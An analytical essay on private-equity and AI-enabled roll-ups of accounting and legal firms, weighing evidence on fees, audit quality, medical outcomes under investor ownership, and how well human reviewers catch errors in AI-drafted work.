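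The absence of known cases is also weaker evidence than it sounds. By Botic's count, none of the 25 largest American firms had private equity funding in 2020, and 12 had taken it by January 2026. A bad audit can take years to be discovered, and state boards sometimes don't know that a firm has new owners. Mullen's remark covers only audits, which are a small part of what roll-ups buy.

Even in audits, a partner can own the firm and sign the opinion without controlling the hours of work behind it. In practice, the audit partners and their teams work for the investor-owned company, which leases them to the audit firm. IFAC says a good administrative services agreement can protect audit budgets and staff pay from the investors' influence. This protection is contractual, so its strength depends on the terms the audit partners negotiated during the sale.

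### The rules guard the wrong thing

Reformers of legal services start with people who have no lawyer. If someone facing eviction can't afford one, no professional reviews their papers, and a rule that protects careful review by lawyers doesn't help them. They would be better off with a service that makes occasional mistakes, as long as it makes fewer than they would alone.

Hadfield (2019), in *Legal Markets*, argues that lawyers' self-regulation has produced closed markets and discouraged investment in legal technology, and that it is delaying the new forms of regulation that AI will require. Open Law Lab's *The future of legal business models and regulation* summarizes her proposal to a California Bar task force, under which large companies not run by lawyers would employ lawyers and share revenue with them. A regulator would oversee the company instead of each individual and base its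 rules on risks and outcomes.

Under such a system, a company that drafts wills might have to submit a random sample to outside examiners each year, and lose its permission to operate if too many were defective. The regulator would not restrict who owned the company or require a lawyer to sign each will. The company could limit human review to where it reduced errors.

Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025) describes how two states loosened their rules in 2020. Arizona abolished its restrictions on who may own law firms and share fees with lawyers, and Utah began granting waivers to approved companies. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that AI will not make good legal outcomes cheaper by default, even if it makes legal work abundant. It lists professional regulation and human oversight among the bottlenecks.

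Not all the reformers want investors to own law firms. *Justice Futures* (2025), a chapter from *Rethinking the Lawyers' Monopoly*, favours relaxing the rules on who may provide legal help and treats changes to ownership as slower and less proven. Someone could accept that argument and still oppose a roll-up of law firms.

Measuring results is the hard part. Botic complains that auditing has no agreed definition of quality, though he cites a useful one from Linda DeAngelo in 1981, the probability that an auditor both finds an existing misstatement and reports it. Nobody can observe that probability directly, because some misstatements are never discovered. If the regulator counts only what is easy to count, such as complaints or turnaround times, companies will improve those and neglect the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem would then reappear between the regulator and the company. Re-examining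 a random sample of finished work avoids some of this, but it needs funding.

Some auditors support a milder version of the idea. The accounting firm RSM US told the PCAOB that inspectors should check whether auditors used sound judgement in critical areas and pay less attention to documentation formalities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). That would change what inspectors look for but not the rules on ownership and sign-off.

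The reformers' case also applies only partly to accounting. The law requires listed companies to have audits, so they don't go without one when audits are expensive. The argument applies much better to small businesses and individuals who do their own taxes.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions of fact or law.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
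| Does investor ownership lower the quality of professional work? | Owners must show that they differ from other investors, and reformers must explain why ownership bans should go. | Critics lose their main premise, provided the evidence covers a full holding period and a resale. |
| Do licensed reviewers catch most of the errors that AI makes? | Sign-off is worth keeping, and critics have less to fear from AI drafts. | People who trust the safeguards lose the most, because a signature then adds little protection. |
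| Was review good before the purchase? | Owners must show that fewer errors escape, since faster work is no longer enough. | Critics have less to defend, even where owners cut review time. |
| Do the rules reach an owner's choices about staffing, hours and software? | The safeguards are stronger than critics think. | People who trust the safeguards should want wider rules, such as those Oregon's board discussed in 2025. |
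| Do investors pay when an error gets through? | Careless review costs the owner money, which supports Stagner, and reformers can rely on liability instead of bans. | The brand is the owner's main reason for care, which favours the critics. |
| Can people learn to review work they have never done themselves? | Botic's worry about junior staff mostly disappears. | Good results today may depend on skills that are running out, so owners and people who trust the safeguards should both be less confident. |

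The effect on oversight could differ between professions, and between types of error within one firm. AI might catch more transposed digits and mismatched forms, while fewer accountants notice that a client with two children has claimed for only one. Critics and owners would then both have evidence for their views, and whether clients were better off overall would depend on what each kind of error costs them.

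## Does ownership by investors lower the quality of professional work?

Investor ownership sometimes lowers the quality of medical care, and researchers mainly suspect staff cuts as the cause. In accounting, nobody appears to have compared how many errors reach clients before and after investors buy a firm. Researchers know how acquired accounting firms grow and what they charge, and they have some indirect evidence of how audits change. Nearly all of this evidence concerns private equity in general, and most of it dates from before firms used AI to draft professional work.

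### Acquired accounting firms grow and charge more

*Financializing the Professions* (Abramova and Barrios, 2025), the broadest study of accounting, links more than 3,600 private equity transactions from 1999 to 2024 to records of mergers, employment and audit fees. According to *How Private Equity Is Quietly Rewriting the Rules of Professions* (Barrios, 2026), an acquired firm employs about 40 percent more people within two years, and its chance of buying another firm within three years rises by 30 to 50 percentage points. The share of its revenue from tax, consulting and other non-audit services rises by more than 10 percentage points.

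The owner doesn't appear to have stripped the firm of its staff, but headcount is a poor guide to how carefully people check their work. Some of the new employees probably came with firms the group bought. A firm of 100 people that buys a firm of 40 grows by 40 percent without hiring anyone. The workload may also have grown faster than the staff.

The study's most striking result is that audit fees rise after private equity buys into the auditor. American law requires many pension and other employee benefit plans to have a yearly audit, and the work follows detailed rules that change little. Within a year of the investment, the same plan pays the same auditor about 7 to 12 percent more. Within three to four years, fees are 20 to 30 percent higher than in closely matched comparisons, or an extra $4,000 to $6,000 a year on a $20,000 audit.

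A before-and-after comparison could mislead here, because firms that attract investors may already have been raising their fees faster than others. Difference-in-differences partly addresses this problem by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group, but it works only if the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. Abramova and Barrios therefore checked the fee result with synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives the most weight to unaffected cases whose earlier fees followed a similar path.

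If fees at acquired firms rise from $20,000 to $24,000 while fees in the weighted comparison rise from $20,000 to $21,000, the method attributes the extra $3,000 to the deal. It can't rule out another change at the same time, such as the arrival of a new managing partner who invited the investors in and also wanted higher prices.

Higher fees could pay for better audits or simply increase profits. Barrios thinks market power more plausibly explains the higher fees, because the rules and the clients hardly changed. But auditors can do more or less work under the same rules, and the US Labor Department has found serious deficiencies in many benefit-plan audits, so quality could have improved. Figures on the hours spent on each audit would help settle this. Barrios also writes that outside capital does not necessarily reduce quality.

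The deals also leave accountants with fewer employers to choose from. Within five years, affected metropolitan areas are 8 to 12 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth for employer concentration in tax and financial analysis jobs. Barrios is mainly concerned about pay, but concentration could also affect oversight. An accountant who thinks her employer allows too little time for review will find it harder to leave if the same group owns most of the other firms in town.

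### The search for an effect on audit quality

In a speech titled *Audit Quality in a Changing World*, the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, asked researchers to help find out how private equity investment affects accounting firms. One attempt to find out uses a registered report, in which a journal judges the research plan before the results are known. This makes it harder for researchers to drop a finding because it is dull or inconvenient.

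*Does Private Equity Investment in Accounting Firms Affect Perceived and Actual Audit Quality?* (Borysoff, Conaway and Riedl, 2024) proposed such a report on the listed clients of seven American accounting firms that had announced private equity deals between August 2021 and March 2024. The researchers do not appear to have published results by early December 2026. Their plan is still useful because it shows how much of audit quality anyone can study from public data.

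Part of the plan concerns what shareholders think. If they expect PE to make audits worse, the share prices of an auditor's clients should fall when the auditor announces a deal. The researchers would estimate this equation:

abnormal return = β₀ + β₁ × Treat + β₂ × (Treat × Announce) + β₃ × Announce + controls

The abnormal return is the part of a share's movement that the wider market does not explain. *Treat* is 1 for a company whose auditor took PE money and 0 otherwise, and *Announce* is 1 on the day of the announcement. The coefficient of interest is β₂. If affected clients fall by 0.5 percent on the day, other companies fall by 0.1 percent, and the two groups move together on ordinary days, β₂ is −0.4 percentage points.

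This measures what shareholders think of audits, and they cannot see the checking any better than clients can. The rest of the plan therefore uses a similar equation with signs of quality taken from the clients' accounts. One sign is the size of discretionary accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit that has not arrived as cash, such as a sale the customer has yet to pay for. If a company reports $10 million of profit but received only $6 million of it in cash, its accruals are $4 million. If a statistical model predicts $3 million for a company of that kind, the remaining $1 million is discretionary. A large discretionary amount may mean that managers stretched their estimates and the auditor let them.

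The other main sign is whether a company just reaches a target, such as making a profit or matching last year's. Managers who would otherwise fall slightly short have a reason to inflate the figures slightly, and a strict auditor should stop more of them. Both signs are rough, because a company can have unusual accruals for honest reasons or really earn slightly more than it did last year.

PE firms also choose which auditors to buy, so the acquired ones may differ from the rest. Borysoff and colleagues planned to reweight the comparison companies to resemble the affected ones, and to repeat the tests without clients of the four largest auditors. They also found a natural check in the accounting firm RSM, which announced in January 2022 that it was selling its whole wealth management business to a PE firm. RSM's partners kept no stake in the business, so its audit clients should show no effect.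 If their accounts changed in the same way as those of the affected companies, something other than PE ownership would be the likely cause.

This study would have limits even if it were run well. With only seven accounting firms, one badly managed firm could account for the result. The pandemic distorts the earlier years, and the two largest deals had hardly taken effect when the researchers wrote the plan.

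A team at the University of Connecticut is further along. Doan (2026) lists its registered report, written with Steven Utke, Ying Zhou and Youli Zou, as under revision for Management Science. In early findings summarized by the Dutch regulator, the AFM, audit firms hire more people after a private equity investment, but mostly for tax and advisory work. Revenue from non-audit services rises while audit revenue stays the same. Audit quality may hold up if the owners leave audits alone, but it could still suffer if the best staff move to the growing non-audit business.

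Neither project counts escaped errors directly, partly because known ones are so rare. The closest public measure is the restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* lists one restatement among the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025. At that rate, researchers would need about 7,000 audits in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the rate. At its 2025 pace, the PCAOB would take more than 40 years to review enough audits for both groups.

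Inspection deficiencies are much more common, but they don't answer the question either. According to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, the 2025 deficiency rate was 33 percent at Grant Thornton, which has a private equity owner, and 34 percent at BDO USA, which has an employee share plan, but two firms are far too few to isolate the effect of ownership.

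People inside PE-owned firms describe pressure. In a research poster from Florida State University, Oria, Weides and Myers report interviews that revealed tension over short-term performance and professional autonomy. Researchers still need the larger studies to find out whether that pressure changes the work.

### Dutch audits before and after a deal

The AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, has come closest to examining the work directly. It collected data on 3,100 audits from 2022 to February 2025 by firms that work with private equity investors, and compared audits signed before each deal with those signed after it. None of the firms was licensed to audit public interest entities.

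| Measure | Average before | Average after | Change under different investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits with at least one quality control, such as a second review | 62.6% | 67.2% | From a fall of 48% to a rise of 116% |
| Significant risks identified per audit | 3.87 | 3.74 | From a fall of 11% to a rise of 24% |
| Signing auditor's share of the hours | 10.4% | 9.3% | Some fell; others rose by 7% to 54% |
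| Audits in which the firm identified a threat to its independence | 58.8% | 65.6% | From a fall of 42% to a rise of 56% |

The averages give some support to both sides. After a deal, firms used quality controls more often, but the auditor who signs the opinion did a smaller share of the work. The differences between investors are much larger than these average changes, so which investor a firm has may matter more than whether it has one.

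The AFM did not compare these firms with firms that had no PE investor, but its later figures allow a rough comparison for quality controls. Across all Dutch firms with the same type of licence, the share of audits with at least one control rose from 61.5 percent in 2023 to 62.0 percent in 2024, according to the AFM's *Trend Monitor 2026*. The increase in percentage points was nearly ten times as large at PE-backed firms. The periods don't match exactly and the national figure includes the PE-backed firms, so this is only a hint that investors may have helped on this measure.

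The fall in the signing auditor's share of hours may also have other explanations. Dutch firms have been sending more audit work to outside service centres. In audits that use them, outsourced hours rose from 9 percent of the total in 2022 to 17 percent in 2025. If the extra hours are routine work, the signing auditor's share can fall even if they spend just as long on the file.

The measures can be hard to interpret. An auditor who identifies fewer significant risks may be cutting back on work or may have safer clients, and a firm that reports more threats to its independence may face more of them or may be checking more carefully. The firms supplied the data themselves and did not all interpret the questions the same way. The AFM adds that some changes may have begun before the investors arrived, and it draws no conclusion about causes.

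There will soon be more firms backed by private equity (PE) to study. *Trend Monitor 2026* raised the estimated share of these audits done by PE-backed firms in 2025 from 30 to 36 percent. Investors are also buying audit firms elsewhere in Europe. Accountancy Europe's *Private equity in accountancy and audit sector* (2026) counts 385 PE deals in 2025, of which 139 involved firms that do audits. In the first four months of 2026, 62 of 131 deals involved such firms.

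British regulators have so far published more concerns about investor ownership than measurements of its effect on quality. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) describes external investment as a source of both opportunities and new risks. According to Raconteur's *Private equity's accountancy binge risks implosion*, the FRC raised its risk rating for private equity ownership because of worries about audit quality and long-term client relationships. The higher rating is a reason to inspect these firms more closely, but it does not mean that inspectors found more mistakes in their work.

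### Medicine, where the outcomes are on record

Medical researchers have much better data. American hospitals and nursing homes bill Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people, for each patient's stay. Researchers can therefore follow millions of patients and see who fell, caught an infection or died.

In a 2023 study in the medical journal JAMA, Sneha Kannan, Joseph Bruch and Zirui Song compared 51 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 259 similar hospitals that were not. They used records of about 4.8 million stays, from three years before each purchase to three years after. Relative to the comparison hospitals, complications that patients developed in hospital rose by 25 percent at the bought hospitals, and falls rose by 27 percent. Bloodstream infections from central lines, tubes placed in a large vein, rose by 38 percent, even though the bought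 hospitals placed fewer of them.

Complications rose by 4.6 per 10,000 hospital stays, from about 18. No patient could notice that, and a hospital manager probably couldn't either without careful records. A tax group would be even less likely to notice a one-quarter rise in errors that get past review, because an overlooked deduction doesn't lead to anything as visible as a hospital readmission.

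Deaths, however, fell slightly in the acquired hospitals relative to the others, with no difference 30 days after discharge. The fall may be because the acquired hospitals were treating somewhat younger patients after the acquisition and transferring more of them elsewhere.

Atul Gupta and colleagues faced a similar problem in a study of American nursing homes, published in the Review of Financial Studies in 2024. PE-owned homes admitted healthier patients, so a plain comparison would have made their care look better than it was. The researchers instead used differences in where patients lived. People tend to choose a nearby home, so of two similar patients leaving hospital, the one who lives closer to a PE-owned home is more likely to go there. If distance affects health only through the choice of home, they could measure the effect of ownership by comparing death rates between patients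 who lived nearer to and farther from PE-owned homes. The researchers estimated that going to a PE-owned home raised deaths within 90 days by 11 percent among short-stay Medicare patients. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also declined.

Later work on hospitals also links harm to staffing. In 2025, Kannan, Song and colleagues reported in Annals of Internal Medicine that after a PE purchase, deaths in emergency departments rose by about 7 per 10,000 visits, or 13 percent, relative to comparison hospitals. Spending on emergency department salaries fell by about 18 percent. The timing is consistent with understaffing having caused the additional deaths, although new owners change many things at once.

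Other studies found no harm, or even a benefit. In 2022 Marcelo Cerullo and colleagues studied Medicare patients with one of five acute conditions. Deaths from heart attacks fell at PE-owned hospitals compared with others, and there was no clear change for the other four conditions. The AFM cites a Dutch government study that found little or no difference between healthcare providers with and without PE, though it also cites a review of 55 international studies that associated PE with higher costs and, regularly, with worse care. Both findings can be right, because Dutch and American providers work under different rules and payment systems.

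I put a lot of weight on whether customers and regulators can see the quality in question. The US government publishes the success rates that fertility clinics report. Ambar La Forgia and Julia Bodner found that clinics carried out about 27 percent more IVF cycles after a chain bought them, and their success rates rose by about 14 percent. The study covered chains in general, some of which have PE owners. Dutch research on childcare, also summarized by the AFM, found a similar pattern. Across more than 9,500 daycare centres, PE-financed organizations had fewer administrative violations but more violations of employment rules, and they charged higher prices.

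These results fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory that strong incentives improve the parts of a job that are easy to measure while the other parts get worse. They don't prove it, since hospital falls and infections are measured too, at least by researchers. But patients choosing a hospital are much less likely to look up its infection rate than couples choosing a fertility clinic are to look up its success rate.

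### How much carries over to AI-enabled roll-ups

A tax client is in a worse position than either group of patients because she has no published error rate to look up. The medical results that showed harm are therefore more relevant to a tax roll-up than the encouraging ones from fertility clinics. The size of the medical effects can't be applied to tax work, because the work and the likely cause of harm are so different.

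When a nursing home employs fewer nurses, fewer people are there to notice that a patient has stopped eating, and nothing takes their place. Researchers suspect this kind of cut in medicine. A firm that saves only the hours spent entering figures from wage statements has not made such a cut, because Tax AI still does the data entry. If the firm also shortens review, it comes much closer, although better drafts may make up for some of the lost checking.

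A study of hospital buyouts by Janet Gao, Yongseok Kim and Merih Sevilir suggests that the effect on quality depends partly on which jobs are cut. They found that acquired hospitals made longer-lasting cuts to administrative staff than to clinical staff, with no increase in death rates. AI-enabled roll-ups aim for a similar result, with software doing the clerical work and professionals keeping their time for judgement. Thrive's pilot doesn't show whether this happened, because its published results don't report review time separately.

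AI also makes some of the usual warning signs harder to interpret. Suppose a signing auditor spends 10 hours on a 100-hour audit, and software then removes 30 hours of junior work. The auditor's share of the hours rises from 10 percent to about 14 percent, so the auditor looks more involved on the AFM's measure despite doing the same work as before. The auditor would still look more involved after cutting an hour and a half of their own work.

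The mix of clients can distort comparisons of quality, as the mix of patients can. Software handles simple returns best, so a group may turn away people with complicated affairs or charge them more. Its error rate would then fall even if it did the same quality of work for its remaining clients. If it takes on harder work instead, its error rate may rise for reasons unrelated to ownership.

Thrive plans to keep its firms indefinitely, which removes the danger that quality falls after a sale. The AFM cites American research in other industries, which found that investment in innovation fell after a PE owner sold a company, and a warning from the US Securities and Exchange Commission that an audit firm's quality controls may weaken after the first investor leaves. But the harm in the hospital studies appeared within three years of a purchase, which is usually before a PE owner sells. A longer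 holding period would prevent that kind of harm only if owners made the cuts because they expected to sell. An owner that never sells its firms may still need fast profit growth to raise money from its own investors at a high valuation.

Debt may be another difference. If a business earns $10 million on $100 million of assets, half of them financed by loans at 8 percent, it pays $4 million in interest and the owners earn 12 percent on their $50 million. If earnings fall to $7 million, the owners' return halves to 6 percent. The AFM worries that such financial pressure leads audit firms to take risks with quality. A roll-up that buys firms mostly with its investors' own money can better withstand a bad year, but the owners have not published enough about their borrowing to show how large the difference is.

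Partners in an accounting roll-up keep stakes in the business, which may distinguish it from a nursing home chain, where the nurses rarely own shares. But Borysoff and colleagues note that partners in PE-backed accounting firms also keep an interest in the company that investors buy into. If Abramova and Barrios are right about market power, these stakes did not prevent higher fees, and partners who own shares may welcome higher fees.

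The findings on fees probably apply to AI-enabled roll-ups better than the findings on quality do, because the fee effects seem to come from buying and combining many firms, which these roll-ups also do. Automation could push fees down by making each job cheaper to do. Whether clients get any of that saving depends on how many other firms they can turn to and whether those firms can buy similar software without selling to an investor.

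## Do licensed reviewers catch the errors that AI makes?

Licensed reviewers catch some of the errors in AI drafts, but in the experiment closest to tax review they missed about two-thirds. Most of the people studied were doctors, and nobody appears to have published a test of accountants checking AI-drafted tax returns that contained known errors.

A reviewer can fail in two ways, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission errors. In a commission error, the reviewer accepts wrong output despite having evidence against it, as when an accountant approves a roof repair recorded against the wrong house although the invoice shows the right address. In an omission error, the reviewer fails to act because the system gave no prompt, as when the draft and its flags don't mention a client's second job and the accountant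 never asks about one.

### Wrong entries and missing ones

Wrong entries are easier to find than omissions because the reviewer has something to check. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes that found six omissions and one invented entry, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the entry, and the least experienced of them did not.

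The omissions are harder to judge because the same six physicians, when they wrote notes by hand, left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases. The researchers took this as a sign that the items were minor. A fair test of AI drafts also has to count what people leave out when they work without AI.

*For the record*, a review of research on machine-drafted clinical notes, explains that omissions are hard to catch because the reader has to notice that something is missing. Better flags don't solve this. In one version of his simulation of food benefit checks, Chohlas-Wood assumed that reviewers corrected every real error the AI flagged. If reviewers looked only at flags, 21 jurisdictions reached the target error rate, compared with 27 if they also did some ordinary review of unflagged cases.

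### Experiments with planted errors

The experiment closest to tax review is a 2025 simulation by Joshua Biro and colleagues, in which 20 practising primary care physicians reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit each draft before sending it, much as an accountant can correct a return before filing. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. According to epocrates, between 13 and 15 participants failed to address the errors adequately.

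The physicians caught about one-third of the errors. If 5 percent of a firm's draft tax returns had an error and its accountants did no better than these physicians, about 33 faulty returns in every 1,000 would reach clients. However, the physicians may have been less careful because the drafts weren't for real patients, and four faulty drafts are too few to represent all the errors that AI makes.

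Trained reviewers still miss some AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions. Those physicians scored 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three cases with flawed suggestions, the physicians scored about 28 points lower on those cases.

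About 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some never saw the bad advice. The trial shows that 20 hours of training was not enough, but it can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group.

Experience helps more, although an earlier study of radiologists found that it has limits too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. A roll-up that gives the final check to a senior accountant should do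 better than one that gives it to a recent graduate, but even the very experienced radiologists in this study got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

A larger study, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, is more encouraging. Orson Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, with an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that wrong advice with a fluent explanation lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21 percent, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to the AI more than experienced doctors did. Xu attributes the difference to experts testing the AI's reasoning against what they already know, while novices treat the reasoning as evidence.

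These studies don't show whether people accept wrong answers because they come from AI or would accept them from anyone. To find out, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed teachers in Greece identical student work with a wrong score, and varied only whether they said another teacher or an AI system had given it. According to Silicon Canals, 1,339 teachers saw a test case in which the marks on the page added up to eight points but the score shown was five.

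When a score was too harsh, teachers' corrections left 22 percent more unfairness if the score was labeled as an AI's rather than a colleague's, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. For example, if teachers left a colleague's score one point too low on average, they would leave the AI's score 1.22 points too low. The label made no significant difference when the score was too lenient. Because the label's effect is modest, most of the errors that people miss in AI drafts may be ones they would also miss in a colleague's.

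Evidence from real clinics is less alarming than the laboratory results, but it doesn't show how many AI errors got through. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers gave specialists AI reports on their patients before the consultation. The specialists' own notes were statistically indistinguishable from those of colleagues without the reports, so they were probably not copying. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots edited nearly all AI-drafted replies before sending them, though a doctor can shorten a reply and soften its tone while leaving a wrong dose in it.

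### Why checking may get worse as the drafts get better

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe showed this with breast cancer screening in 2013. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in one session, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12 percent.

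An accountant whose software makes an error in one draft out of 100 could become less careful in the same way, but clients may still gain. Suppose the share of drafts with errors falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, while the share of those errors that reviewers miss rises from 12 percent to 30 percent. The number of errors that reach clients would still fall from 12 per 1,000 returns to 3. In a 2023 study of knee scans, AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians from 87.2 to 96.4 percent, even though automation bias caused almost half of the remaining mistakes, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*. The rarity of errors is therefore a weak argument against using AI drafts, though it is a better reason not to assume that a reviewer's signature adds as much as it used to.

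When AI errors are rare, it also costs firms more to reward reviewers for being careful. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two operations professors at the school, who found that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as the AI improves.

A much simpler example than their model shows one way this can happen. Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer $10 worth of effort, and the firm withholds the review fee only if an error later comes to light. When one draft in ten has an error, a careless reviewer has a 10 percent chance of losing the fee, so a fee of $100 is just enough to make care worthwhile. When one draft in 100 has an error, the fee has to be $1,000, which no tax firm will pay to check an ordinary return. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* says a rational firm may then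 rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Professional pride and fear of losing a licence weaken this argument, since they also make accountants careful.

Fluent drafts may also remove useful warnings. When a junior accountant's work has crossed-out figures and missing references, a reviewer knows to look harder. When software records a roof repair against the wrong house, the entry looks as neat as a correct one. This effect is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it covers did not directly test whether fluent language makes automation bias worse.

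The draft also produces what psychologists call anchoring. An accountant who sees $12,400 already entered for repairs only has to decide whether the figure looks reasonable, rather than work out what the repairs cost as a preparer would, and many wrong figures look reasonable.

The effort that review takes also matters. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when an answer is harder to verify. Complicated tax returns are the hardest to verify, and errors in them probably cost clients the most.

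### Reviewers who trust AI too little

Auditors also sometimes trust AI too little. In a 2022 experiment, Benjamin Commerford and colleagues gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's estimate. They told some auditors that the evidence came from their firm's AI system and others that it came from a human specialist. The auditors who were told it came from the AI proposed smaller adjustments to the client's figure. If the AI is right, this distrust leaves more of the client's error in the accounts.

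Radiologists can also undervalue AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that showing AI predictions to professional radiologists did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, although both came from the same scan. The same shadow on an X-ray can mislead both the radiologist and the AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests. A radiologist who overlooks this will be too confident when the AI agrees.

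The doctors and auditors differed more in their tasks than in their professions, so these results don't show that doctors trust AI too much and auditors too little. Accepting the AI's work was the easy choice in Biro's simulation, but in Commerford's it meant an argument with the client. People may lean towards whatever lets them finish. If so, accountants in a roll-up will probably accept too many AI drafts and dismiss too many AI warnings, especially when a warning means calling a busy client in April.

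Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, conclude from Commerford's work that a firm should measure whether the final answers are right rather than how often its staff overrule the software, because a checkpoint that makes accountants more sceptical could also make them reject good advice.

### Remedies and their cost in time

The easiest remedy is to have the reviewer commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. In Xu's study, even physicians deferred more when the AI's suggestion came first. A randomized trial published in 2026, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, seems to contradict this. In the trial, 70 American physicians diagnosed written cases with a custom version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85 percent and those who answered first scored 82 percent, a difference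 that was not statistically significant. Both groups scored higher than the 75 percent that physicians reached with conventional resources.

The two results are compatible. The AI in Everett's trial averaged 87 percent on its own, so deferring to it usually worked. Xu's team looked separately at cases where the AI was wrong, which are the cases a firm needs a reviewer for. Having reviewers answer independently first may do little for the average return but still catch more bad returns.

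Physicians took about 57 seconds longer when they answered first, on cases that lasted ten or eleven minutes, but the difference could have been due to chance. After the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, or about 15 percent, and statistically significant. When the AI could see the physician's answer before giving its own, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. Software that reads an accountant's notes before checking the accountant's work may likewise simply agree with them.

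An accountant who prepared the whole return before opening the AI's draft would lose the time that AI saves. But the accountant could take a few minutes beforehand to list the income and deductions the client should have, using last year's return and a short conversation. The list could also reveal omissions, which source links and flags are poor at revealing. Huang and colleagues propose a similar routine for accounting judgments but have not tested whether it improves them. They warn that accountants could end up following it by rote or become attached to their own first mistake.

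Planting errors is another remedy. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organization tests whether its staff rely too heavily on AI. Airport security has long used a version of this, in which software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. In laboratory experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare ones afterwards.

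Planted errors would also ease the pay problem. If a firm adds errors to 4 percent of drafts on top of the 1 percent that occur naturally, the $1,000 fee in the earlier example falls to $200. The firm can also measure detection directly. If its accountants catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is about 70 percent, give or take 13 points. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the firm can measure care with less noise, so rewarding it costs less. Each planted error takes a few minutes, and the firm needs a reliable way to remove the missed ones before anyone files the return. The errors must include omissions, or accountants will learn to find only wrong figures.

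Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, with a further decision when they disagree. This roughly doubles the reading time. In 2008, Paul Taylor and Henry Potts pooled studies from before modern AI and found that double reading raised cancer detection by about 8 percent compared with one reader, and slightly reduced the number of women called back. *For the record* reports a larger benefit from human checking of notes drafted by speech recognition software. The share with clinically significant errors fell from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. In that study, professional transcriptionists corrected the notes before the doctors signed them, so two people had worked on each one.

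A second reviewer helps less when both tend to miss the same errors. If a quarter of the errors can't be detected from the file and each reviewer catches 80 percent of the rest, one reviewer catches 60 percent of all errors and two catch 72 percent. Two would catch 84 percent if all their misses were independent. A firm that pays for a second accountant would therefore do better to have that person call the client than read the same draft.

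Links to sources take little effort to use once someone has built them. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023, in experiments with maze puzzles, that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check. Links can do the same for a figure on a tax return, but they don't complete the check. When Huang and colleagues tested searches for 18 figures from banks' annual reports, the right page was among the first three results every time, but somebody still had to confirm that the number came from the right row, year and currency.

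Having more to read doesn't always make people more accurate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked laypeople to judge answers from a model they knew was usually right. Seeing arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people who researched the answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

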